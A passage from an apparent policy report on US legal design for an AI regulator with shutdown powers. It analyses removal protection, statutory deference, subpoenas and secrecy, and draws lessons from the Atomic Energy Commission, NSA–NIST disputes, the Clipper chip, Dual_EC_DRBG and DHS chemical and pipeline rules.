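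Congress might be more able to protect an agency's director from at-will removal if the agency only tested models and published the results, without issuing orders. In *Slaughter*, the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which it had earlier described as a possible aid to Congress's own work. The evaluators that Nguyen and colleagues propose could fit this description.

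It is less clear whether such a body could also issue subpoenas. Congressional committees issue them, which suggests that a body helping Congress could too. But the opinion also mentions the FTC's investigations of businesses when describing the commission's executive powers. The safest design would probably let a protected evaluator report a danger and leave the order to an official whom the president can dismiss. The president could ignore the report, but would find it hard to make the evaluator change it.

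Congress might also be able to protect some lower-ranking officials from dismissal. The Court has previously upheld limits on dismissing certain "inferior officers", who work under a department head, and the Congressional Research Service considers their position unsettled. *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that *Slaughter* effectively overruled other precedents as well. If Congress gave a chief evaluator inside Commerce this protection, the courts might therefore strike it down.

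### Substitutes for removal protection

**Fixed terms** remain lawful, but the *Slaughter* opinion describes them as a limit on how long someone may serve that leaves the president free to dismiss them earlier. The FBI director has a ten-year term, and Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 with more than six years left. A fixed term is weak protection by itself, though it can give the Senate regular opportunities to reject a reappointment, and dismissing someone early may be politically embarrassing.

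Boards with several members can provide more protection if Congress also sets voting rules. Suppose an AI commission has five members, with at most three from one party, and needs four votes to stop a model. The president's party could not issue an order alone. But if the president dismissed the two opposition members and nominated no successors, the remaining three could never stop a model. The rule therefore protects well against a politically motivated shutdown but poorly against a president who wants no regulation.

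Rules requiring a minimum number of members have the same weakness. The US Sentencing Commission lost its quorum shortly after Congress changed the law on early release in 2018 and did not revise its guidance until 2023, a delay that would be too long for an AI regulator.

**Separate funding** protects a regulator mainly from Congress, since an agency head chosen by the president can still decline the money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement that lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of seeking it from Congress each year. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom the president had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

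**Mandatory published findings** are probably the strongest substitute. Congress could require an evaluator to publish its results by a set date and send them to Congress at the same time. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general power to set procedures for agencies. Courts can overturn a decision if the agency ignored important evidence, so a developer could use published results to challenge a groundless shutdown. The results would help less if the regulator refused to act, because courts rarely review a decision not to enforce the law.

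**Inspectors general** investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and specific reasons that the law requires. Government Executive (2025) reported that Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule can therefore alert Congress to a suspicious dismissal, but the president can still go ahead with it.

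Homeland Security's inspector general is weaker than Commerce's. The Secretary of Homeland Security can block an audit that needs sensitive information about intelligence or counter-terrorism, provided Congress receives an explanation. The Commerce Secretary has no equivalent power. A misuse of emergency orders at Homeland Security could easily involve intelligence, so the Secretary might be able to block the audits that are most needed.

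### Who decides what the law covers

Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's expertise may persuade them.

Congress can still authorize an agency to define a term. The *Loper Bright* opinion cites a law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by regulation. When Congress delegates in this way, a court decides how far the agency's authority extends and checks that the agency has given good reasons for using it, rather than choosing its own definition.

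*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* and found that judges accepted the agency's reading of the statute in 57% of them. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases where judges found that Congress had delegated discretion, but only four of the 19 where judges considered the statute unambiguous. The 16 of 18 figure somewhat overstates how much delegation helps agencies, because an agency that persuades a court it has discretion has already won much of the argument.

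Courts would probably accept the Kill Switch Act's provision for yearly updates as an express delegation. If the cost of training fell by half, a Secretary who lowered the threshold from $100 million to $50 million and explained the change would have a strong case.

Courts would still set outer limits, and two recent decisions suggest how:

- In U.S. Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. United States* (2026), the Sentencing Commission had express power to describe the "extraordinary and compelling" reasons for releasing a prisoner early. The Court still rejected one of its reasons because it conflicted with Congress's decision not to apply shorter sentences to past cases.
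- A federal appeals judge, John Bush, concluded that a power to define the terms of an exemption for home carers did not let the Labor Department regulate which employers could use it, because none of those terms concerned the employer. Walker and Corcoran (2026), in *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright*, recommend this argument to lawyers who challenge agencies. *Loper Bright* itself had used the same exemption as an example of express delegation.

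A developer could argue that a power to update a definition does not include a power to replace it. A court would probably uphold a lower revenue test, but it might not uphold a rule extending the law to chip makers that run no AI systems. The FRONTIER Act sets a much clearer limit, because the Under Secretary could only raise its thresholds.

The Kill Switch Act does not authorize the Secretary to redefine a "covered incident". Under *Loper Bright*, which has no exception for security agencies, a judge deciding whether the Hugging Face break-in was "structured testing" would therefore not have to accept the department's reading.

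Annual revision would also make court review less useful. A lawsuit over a definition could easily last more than a year, so the Secretary might replace the definition before the court rules on it. Congress could reduce this problem by setting a minimum for each threshold, which would give courts a simple limit to enforce.

### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency says it has found a large new power in an old statute. The Supreme Court used this reasoning to reject a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules.

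The doctrine came up again when Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That law lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency, but no president had used it for tariffs before 2025. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled 6–3 against the tariffs on February 20 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The majority held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

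The government had argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs. Roberts rejected both exceptions, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the opinion. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Law professor Ronald Levin writes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the decision suggests the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed.

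A security agency therefore cannot count on an emergency or a foreign threat to justify a broad reading of an old law. It may still have somewhat more legal latitude than a civilian agency. Roberts relied heavily on the Constitution giving Congress alone the power to impose tariffs, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch foreign affairs. Courts also tend to respect the government's factual judgments about security. The Supreme Court gave them substantial weight in January 2025 when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. A civilian department can get the same treatment if its case concerns national security.

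A new AI statute would avoid most of these problems by naming the powers it grants. The Kill Switch Act expressly allows shutdowns, so a challenge to the power itself would be weak. The SAFE AI Act is more open to challenge. If a testing centre used its power over the growth of models' capabilities to ban all automated AI research, developers would argue that Congress had not clearly authorised a ban.

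The tariff case also shows how slowly courts can correct an emergency measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their decisions during the appeals. The government collected more than $200 billion before it lost. Importers can get refunds, but a developer whose model stayed offline for a year could not recover its place in the market. Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer's request for a stay could therefore matter more than the final judgment.

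### Subpoenas and fines

Agencies of every kind have broad power to subpoena records. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court held that an agency does not need probable cause to demand a company's records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about the FTC, the Court set out a test that courts still use. The investigation must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate simply to check that a company is obeying the law.

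Suppose CISA demanded six months of an AI agent's activity logs after a newspaper reported strange behaviour, and the developer refused. A court might narrow the demand if it covered millions of unrelated customer conversations, but it would probably order the company to hand over that agent's logs. Courts would apply the same test to an independent commission. Whether Congress grants the subpoena power at all matters far more, and the FRONTIER Act does not grant it.

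The rule for physical inspections is stricter. An agency ordinarily needs a warrant to enter business premises without consent, although courts make exceptions for a few closely regulated industries. It is uncertain whether AI development would qualify.

Fines have become harder to impose. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine someone for securities fraud through its in-house judges, because the Constitution guarantees a jury trial in such cases. Two years later, the Court upheld the different system under which the Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that this was lawful because the order did not bind the company. AT&T could have refused to pay, and the Justice Department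 would then have had to prove the whole case to a jury.

The Kill Switch Act's fines could therefore be open to legal challenge if Homeland Security tried to collect them without going to court. The department could argue that failing to maintain a kill switch is a new kind of offence, unlike fraud, which common-law courts have long tried before juries. But in *Jarkesy* the Supreme Court treated the fine's punitive nature as the most important factor. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the system for communications penalties, which resembles the one under the Atomic Energy Act, according to E&E News' *Justices steer clear of energy enforcement in FCC fight*.

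This would make fines slower and give the Justice Department partial control over them. If the Attorney General declined to sue, a developer that refused to pay would owe nothing. Congress could let the regulator bring its own cases, but after *Slaughter* the president could still dismiss officials who brought unwelcome ones. Stop orders are less vulnerable to a challenge under *Jarkesy*, because the right to a jury mainly applies to claims for money, and courts have traditionally issued orders to act or stop acting without a jury.

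### Legal routes to secrecy

US law exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function" from the usual public comment process. The exemption depends on what the rule does rather than which agency issues it, and courts have read it narrowly. Even a security agency such as Homeland Security would probably have to take comments on a rule on how American companies must build shutdown controls, unless the AI statute said otherwise. Any agency can also skip comments for "good cause", such as a real emergency.

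Commerce has a broader exemption when it uses export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of this work from the usual public comment requirements and from the statute normally used to challenge agencies in court. A civilian department can therefore face fewer procedural limits than a security agency. Developers can still bring constitutional claims. The dispute over the June order against Anthropic tested some of these limits.

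Classification gives security agencies a more practical advantage. The president decides who may classify information and has given this authority to some civilian officials, including the Commerce Secretary. But the president also controls access to secrets, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court said judges should be reluctant to second-guess decisions about security clearances. An administration that disliked an AI commission could leave its members without the intelligence they needed. However, the government can classify only information it owns, produces or controls, so a developer's own test results do not become secret just because they are alarming.

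The Freedom of Information Act applies to both kinds of regulator. Its exemptions cover properly classified records, trade secrets and confidential business information, and anything that another statute protects. Commerce could therefore withhold a developer's account of how its model helped design a pathogen. A 2002 law also lets Homeland Security withhold information about critical infrastructure that companies give it voluntarily. That law would not cover reports that an AI law made compulsory, which may be why the Kill Switch Act includes its own exemption.

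Some security agencies have much stronger protection from records requests than Homeland Security. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost any information about its activities, whether or not it is classified. If the NSA tested frontier models, even routine results could be exempt from records requests.

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 would generally require a traditional commission to meet in public, because it covers agencies led by several presidential appointees. The Act makes exceptions for classified information and trade secrets. To discuss a shutdown privately, the commissioners would first have to establish that an exception applied. They would also have to keep a record of most closed meetings, which a court could later examine. A cabinet secretary can discuss a shutdown privately with advisers without meeting these requirements.

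## Nuclear energy and computer security as earlier disputes over civilian control

Congress has twice refused to give a military body the leading role in controlling a new technology with civilian uses. In 1946 it put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the mixed military and civilian one that the Army wanted. In 1987 it moved responsibility for the security of ordinary government computers from the National Security Agency (NSA) to a civilian agency. But the atomic commission was far more secretive than the scientists who had campaigned for civilian control wanted, and the civilian computer agency still depended on the NSA for decades.

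### The Army's bill and the scientists' revolt

When the Second World War ended, the Army still ran the laboratories and plants of the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. Army lawyers had already helped draft peacetime legislation, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The May–Johnson bill would have put all forms of atomic energy under the control of a commission of military and civilian experts (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

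Some of the project's most famous scientists, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. They had put up with Army control during the war, but they feared that in peacetime it would stop scientists from discussing their work freely. They sent many protests to the House Military Affairs Committee, and TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some talked of breaking Army security rules to force a confrontation.

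The protests slowed the bill, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a procedural manoeuvre, and President Harry Truman withdrew his support. On December 20 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill that gave the armed forces very little say. Truman (1946) wrote to McMahon in February that the commissioners should all be civilians.

General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, feared that a civilian commission would let bomb secrets leak. Atomic Archive recounts that he objected to the McMahon bill's weak security provisions and low military presence. He also disliked its requirement that commissioners work full time, because he thought more eminent people would accept a part-time post. His worries about leaks looked more reasonable after news broke in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information, and Congress became much less willing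 to relax security. Senator Vandenberg then pressed for a formal military role in the bill, and the final law was a compromise.

### What Congress decided in 1946

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission with five members serving staggered terms. It barred them from any other employment. This full-time rule, which Groves disliked, kept serving officers out in practice, though the Act does not say that members must be civilians. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same limits that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission until *Slaughter*.

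The armed forces still had considerable influence. One of their members had to head the commission's Division of Military Application, and a Military Liaison Committee was entitled to full information about anything it considered relevant to weapons. If the commission had wanted to move plutonium from weapons research to experimental reactors, for example, it would have had to consult the committee first. If the committee objected, it could complain to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, who could take the matter to the president for a final decision. The president also decided each year how much bomb material to produce, and could order the commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the military eventually gained custody of most of the weapons.

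The commission therefore had substantial independence on civilian questions and much less on military ones. An AI law could make the same distinction, for instance by letting a president overrule the regulator on a model the armed forces use but not on a commercial release. The distinction would be harder to make for AI, because the armed forces often use the same models as everyone else.

Within its field, the commission had more power than almost any proposed AI regulator. It owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and could bring new materials under the law by determining that they could release substantial nuclear energy. It could subpoena witnesses and documents, inspect laboratories, and issue and revoke licences. But to stop someone who was about to break the law, it needed a court order, much as an AI regulator would under Anthropic's draft bill.

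Congress also oversaw the commission closely. Before licensing any new commercial use of atomic energy, the commission had to send a report through the president to Congress and wait 90 days. A joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives could issue subpoenas, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". A similar committee could be useful for AI, because some of a regulator's findings will be too dangerous to publish, but someone outside the executive branch should still see them.

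### Secrecy under civilian control

The Act made almost everything about atomic energy secret from the start. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Data stayed restricted unless the commission determined that it could safely be published. The definition made no exception for private research, so a university physicist who worked out a better reactor design without government help could have created restricted data.

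The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set harsher penalties than those that had outraged the scientists in the May–Johnson bill. Someone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it, and up to 20 years in prison otherwise. The FBI had to investigate almost everyone the Atomic Energy Commission hired. The Act also prohibited exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. This shut out even Britain, a wartime partner in building the bomb.

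Some of this secrecy was sensible, given what a bomb could do. But the Act also required the commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas", and let it decide how much to release. The commission sometimes kept secrets for much worse reasons than national security. A memorandum of April 1947 directed that documents about experiments on humans be classified if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The scientists had won civilian control of atomic energy but lost much of the argument over secrecy.

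### A promoter that was also the regulator

The 1946 Act directed the commission to build bombs, foster research and set safety standards. At first these jobs rarely conflicted, because there were no privately owned power reactors to regulate. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's *Atomic Energy Acts* notes that experts at the time did not see the technology as a threat to public safety.

That changed when the U.S. Congress let private companies into the nuclear business. *Public Law 703* (1954) provided for construction permits, operating licences, hearings and court review. The commission now had to persuade electricity companies to build reactors while refusing permits for unsafe ones.

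The conflict appeared almost immediately, in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie south of Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident that it could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld their report and granted the construction permit anyway. The next year Congress required the advisers to publish their reports on reactors. Part of Fermi 1's core melted in 1966, although no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

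Fermi 1 was only one reactor, and the commission could argue that a construction permit did not yet allow the plant to operate. But the commission's critics had more evidence by the early 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's licensing rules required too little consideration of environmental harm. During long hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant, some of the commission's own researchers said they doubted that the systems would work as claimed.

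This pattern fits Biber's theory that agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with their other goals. The commission could count new reactors but not the accidents that stricter rules had prevented. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal did not help, because the pressure to approve reactors came from the commission's statutory mission.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy, took on weapons and the promotion of nuclear energy. Congress again gave the safety regulator five members protected from dismissal, which suggests that it blamed the old commission's conflicting tasks more than its structure.

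For AI, this is more of a warning about the Commerce Department than about Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act would place its regulator in a department whose main job is to help American business. A separate office and budget would help, but the same Secretary would still be responsible for both AI safety and business promotion.

### The NSA as national manager

By the early 1980s federal agencies kept tax, benefit and health records on computers that they often protected badly. In 1985 GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed 25 systems at 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. Only two offered adequate training in computer security.

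In 1984, President Ronald Reagan issued the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, usually called NSDD-145. It made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government communications and computers, with the power to "review and approve all standards" in the field. The National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, had been writing standards for civilian computers. Under the directive, it could issue new security standards only with the approval of a steering group chaired by the president's national security adviser.

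The argument for this arrangement was that the NSA had spent decades making and breaking codes, while civilian agencies were making elementary mistakes such as failing to change passwords. NSDD-145 also limited the NSA, which could not examine another department's computers without that department head's permission. The directive called for encouraging and assisting private companies, not commanding them. Even auditors approved at first, and in June 1985 GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* called the directive a positive step.

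Others worried about where the directive might lead. It covered "sensitive" information as well as classified secrets but did not define "sensitive". Defence and intelligence agencies had 12 of the 22 votes on the committee that wrote the detailed policies, and civilian agencies had the other 10. Representative Dan Glickman pointed out that the White House might avoid public notice and congressional oversight altogether by calling a rule a national security directive. The inspector general of the health department, the largest civilian agency, told Congress that he had not seen the directive before it came out, although an official who had worked on it said that every agency had been invited to the meetings.

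### "Sensitive" information and the database companies

In October 1986 the White House finally defined the term in *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (Poindexter, 1986). The definition included anything whose loss or disclosure could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests", which covered economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and many other kinds of information. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, left each agency to decide which of its own records qualified. But Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on.

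The policy applied to federal agencies and their contractors, but officials soon gave private companies reason to think it might extend to them. On November 11 Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon official, told a convention of database companies that the only question was "where will the controls be applied?", according to Physics Today's *Making waves*. Jack Simpson, who ran Mead Data Central, which operated the legal database LEXIS and its news counterpart NEXIS, recalled that the companies asked how they could possibly deny access to customers or police their systems.

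Officials feared that a foreign spy could assemble a secret from many harmless pieces, such as a list of research grants, a few journal articles and a supplier's catalogue. This "mosaic" problem is real, and AI worsens it by making the pieces much easier to find and combine. But the concern has no natural limit, because almost any fact could be part of a mosaic. Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) reports that a Pentagon paper cited no evidence for its claim that public databases were saving Soviet military industries years of research.

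Banks complained that the NSA planned to stop certifying the Data Encryption Standard after 1988. They used this civilian standard to protect money transfers, and a security manager at BankAmerica testified that the NSA's plan was already slowing the development of secure transfers. The NSA's refusal to endorse a product could be enough to make banks hesitate, even without an order.

The White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987 after negotiations with Congress. NSDD-145 itself remained in force, and Congress wanted a permanent rule.

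### The Computer Security Act of 1987

Congress gave the National Bureau of Standards responsibility for protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. The bureau would take technical advice from the NSA but decide for itself whether that advice suited civilian agencies. Its parent department, Commerce, could make the resulting standards compulsory. The president could reject or change a standard, but could not delegate that power and had to notify Congress of its use. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill, explains that the law would also give no agency new power to restrict private databases or withhold public records.

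The NSA's director, General William Odom, argued that the bill would make two agencies do the same work. This was a reasonable worry, since the same password flaw could expose crop statistics or missile designs. Supporters replied that military and civilian systems required different priorities. A military agency can accept an expensive, inconvenient system to keep a secret, but a benefits office also has to serve the public and control its costs.

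The more serious problem was that the bureau lacked the people to do the job, and Congress could not transfer decades of experience in cryptography along with legal authority. Kammer supported the bill, but admitted that the NSA had some technical skills that the bureau was unlikely ever to acquire. Milton Socolar, a senior GAO official, also supported it, but warned in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (Socolar, 1987) that the bureau's capability would need to be "significantly enhanced".

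### How the NSA kept its influence

The bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. In March 1989 it signed a memorandum with the NSA on how to carry out the new law. They set up a working group with three members from each agency to review new security techniques for civilian systems before the public saw them.

If NIST wanted to develop an encryption method that the NSA thought would make foreign communications harder to read, the NSA could object. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, and it could then go to the president. NIST had to stop work on the matter until the dispute was resolved. Under the law, NIST would decide and the president could then publicly overrule it, but the memorandum let the NSA privately delay NIST's decision.

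The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, said the memorandum provided "a structure for discussions". NIST also maintained that the working group could review only proposed research and could not veto standards. The NSA wanted an early review because, if it waited until NIST proposed a standard in public, a foreign government could copy the technique even if NIST later dropped it.

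GAO told Congress in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (Socolar, 1989) that the NSA appeared to have kept much of the influence that the law was meant to reduce. Even if the working group reviewed only research, the NSA could cause significant delay. The memorandum also required NIST to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without checking them and to ask for the NSA's help on all cryptographic methods.

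In July 1990 the White House replaced NSDD-145 with a directive on national security systems. The civilian side had now won completely on paper, but the NSA still had most of the cryptographers.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with legal authorisation. The NSA had designed the chip, and its encryption method, SKIPJACK, was secret. The government split each chip's unique key between two agencies, and an investigator who obtained both parts could decode that phone's calls. NIST managed the system, and the Commerce Department adopted it as a voluntary federal standard in 1994.

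NIST and a division of the Treasury each held part of the key. Splitting the key protected people from a single dishonest clerk, but offered less protection from a president, who was in charge of both agencies. NIST estimated the arrangement would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

*Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, examines the programme. It quotes the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, who told Congress that a Commerce Department standard seemed to be "under the effective control of a Department of Defense agency". NIST could not publish the method behind its own standard because the NSA controlled the secret documents.

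Secrecy also made the design worse. Before each call, a Clipper phone sent a block of data that would help investigators find the right key. The receiving phone checked this block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep trying false blocks until one passed the check. The call would then go through normally, but investigators would get useless data. OTA concluded that a more open inspection could have dealt with such problems before they became sensational news.

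Few people outside government wanted a phone that the government could unlock. The Clipper chip standard was voluntary, so buyers could reject it, and the programme faded away within a few years. Companies could not reject a compulsory AI rule so easily, so a bad one could last much longer.

### The flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG

The next failure was harder to see. Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published four recommended methods for generating them. The NSA had been behind one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

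The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a kind of mathematical curve. It also keeps a secret number, *s*, which changes every time. At each step it does two things:

1. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the result's first coordinate as a random number.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s* and uses the result's first coordinate as the next secret number.

An outsider who sees the random number should be unable to find *s*. But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. The method drops only 16 bits of the coordinate in the first step, so that person can try all 65,536 possibilities and recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

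*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which reveals the next secret number. From then on, that person can predict everything the generator produces. For anyone who does not know *d*, finding it is practically impossible.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out publicly in 2007. The NSA had supplied the points in the standard without explaining how it picked them. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*, and nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew it. NIST left the method in place for six more years, and at least one major security company used it as the default in its software.

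In September 2013, *The New York Times* reported, using documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately put a weakness in the standard. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and withdrew it in April 2014. Outside experts who reviewed the episode for NIST urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

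NIST always had the legal right to reject Dual_EC_DRBG, and it had a public warning that explained the flaw in a few slides. More staff would probably have helped, but NIST also needed to be willing to distrust the NSA, which it had relied on for years and was legally required to consult. An AI regulator that borrowed most of its cyber experts from the NSA could face the same difficulty, especially if the NSA wanted to use a weakness that the regulator ought to get fixed.

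### How much two cases can prove

The Atomic Energy Commission shows that civilian control does not guarantee openness, and NIST shows that a civilian agency may not have the final say in practice even when the law gives it that authority. But two cases cannot show how often either problem occurs, or whether a security agency would have done better.

Neither history includes that comparison. Nobody knows how the May–Johnson commission would have handled Fermi 1. It might have approved the reactor even faster, or it might have focused so much on bombs that it built hardly any power stations. If the NSA had kept its powers under NSDD-145, civilian computers might have been better protected from ordinary hackers but more exposed to the NSA itself.

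These disputes are also famous because something went wrong, while quiet cooperation between civilian and security agencies attracts fewer hearings. When IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s, for example, it worked with the NSA and protected the method against an attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. The NSA also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key. Either decision alone would give a misleading picture of the NSA as a partner.

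AI differs from both cases because private companies hold much of the knowledge. In 1946 the government owned the bomb plants and employed or paid most of the experts, and in computer security NIST's stronger rival was another part of the government. A civilian AI regulator would have to catch up with the security agencies and the companies at once, and might end up relying on one to check the other.

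Congress took 20 years to separate the promotion of private nuclear power from its regulation, and NIST took almost seven years to withdraw a method after a public warning. Those delays are a good reason to give an AI regulator enough staff from the beginning, but the two histories are little help in deciding who should be able to shut down a model immediately in an emergency.

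## Homeland Security's record with rules and subpoenas

The Department of Homeland Security has written binding security rules for chemical plants and pipelines, and it demands records from companies thousands of times a year. It acted within weeks of one emergency but took years over routine regulatory work. Its record with subpoenas is worse, because its agents have repeatedly used customs and immigration powers to try to identify people who criticised the department.

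### The chemical plant backlog

In 2006 Congress told the department to regulate chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The department published its main rule about six months later, in April 2007. Any site with enough of one of 322 listed chemicals had to fill in an online form. The department then sorted the riskiest sites into four tiers, and each site in a tier had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on subjects such as fences, access and cybersecurity. The department would start inspecting a site once it had approved the site's plan.

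The department wrote the rule quickly but was slow to review the plans. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), it had approved no plans by November 2011. An internal memorandum leaked to the press attributed the delay to a shortage of skilled staff and an overcomplicated process. The rule let plants choose how to meet the standards, but reviewers had no guidance and treated the standards as a checklist. Later, specialists reviewed each plan in turn, then passed it to a single quality reviewer. By the time the department issued its first approvals in December 2012, it had spent or committed about $442 million.

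In April 2013 GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,120 plans, at roughly 29 to 37 a month. By that November the department had approved plans for 362 sites, about 8% of those it regulated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility* (2014).

The pace improved greatly after the department started using teams whose members read each plan at the same time. The teams sent defective plans straight back, with an inspector to help fix them. The Washington Times (2015) reported that only about 900 plans remained by April 2015, and that GAO expected the department to finish them in 9 to 12 months.

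The programme was weak at judging threats, which should be a security agency's strength. The department ranked about 90% of the sites because someone might steal their chemicals, and its formula for those sites ignored the terrorist threat. Officials argued that they could not predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical, and that the extra analysis might not be worth its cost. For the other sites, they used five-year-old threat data, unaware that newer figures existed. The formula also treated every site as equally easy to attack, because officials did not trust what companies reported about their defences.

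They had some reason for distrust. In 2015 auditors found that a plant with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia had reported a danger zone of 0.9 miles. The auditors estimated it at 2.4 miles or more.

A frontier AI regulator would oversee perhaps ten companies instead of thousands of sites, so a backlog on this scale is unlikely. But the shortage of skilled staff could easily recur, and so could the problem with self-reported data, because under the Kill Switch Act the department would learn about models mostly from their developers.

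### How the chemical rules disappeared

The programme's legal authority ran out on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it for two years, but opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill two days before the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CISA, which by then ran the programme, explained in a notice reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023) that about 3,300 high-risk sites no longer had to follow the rules or report their chemicals. The agency could only encourage them to keep their security measures in place. Four months later, Murray, the official in charge, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country was without a regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years.

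Homeland Security did not cause this lapse, and an independent commission with an expiry date could expire in the same way. Rasser's proposal for periodic reauthorisation of an AI review agency carries the same risk, because a few senators could end the agency by doing nothing. Congress could instead require regular reviews and leave the rules in force until it votes to change them.

### The pipeline directives

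On May 7, 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast for several days. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of Homeland Security, had given pipeline operators only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. Within three weeks, it issued a binding directive that required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and name a coordinator whom the government could reach at any time. A second directive in July required specific technical measures.

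TSA could act this fast because the law lets it issue a security directive without public comment when transport needs immediate protection. But it knew little about pipeline computers. Operators complained that the second directive required fixes designed for office networks, and that some of these fixes could disrupt the equipment that controls the flow of fuel. TSA had also restricted access to the text, so few outside experts could point out mistakes.

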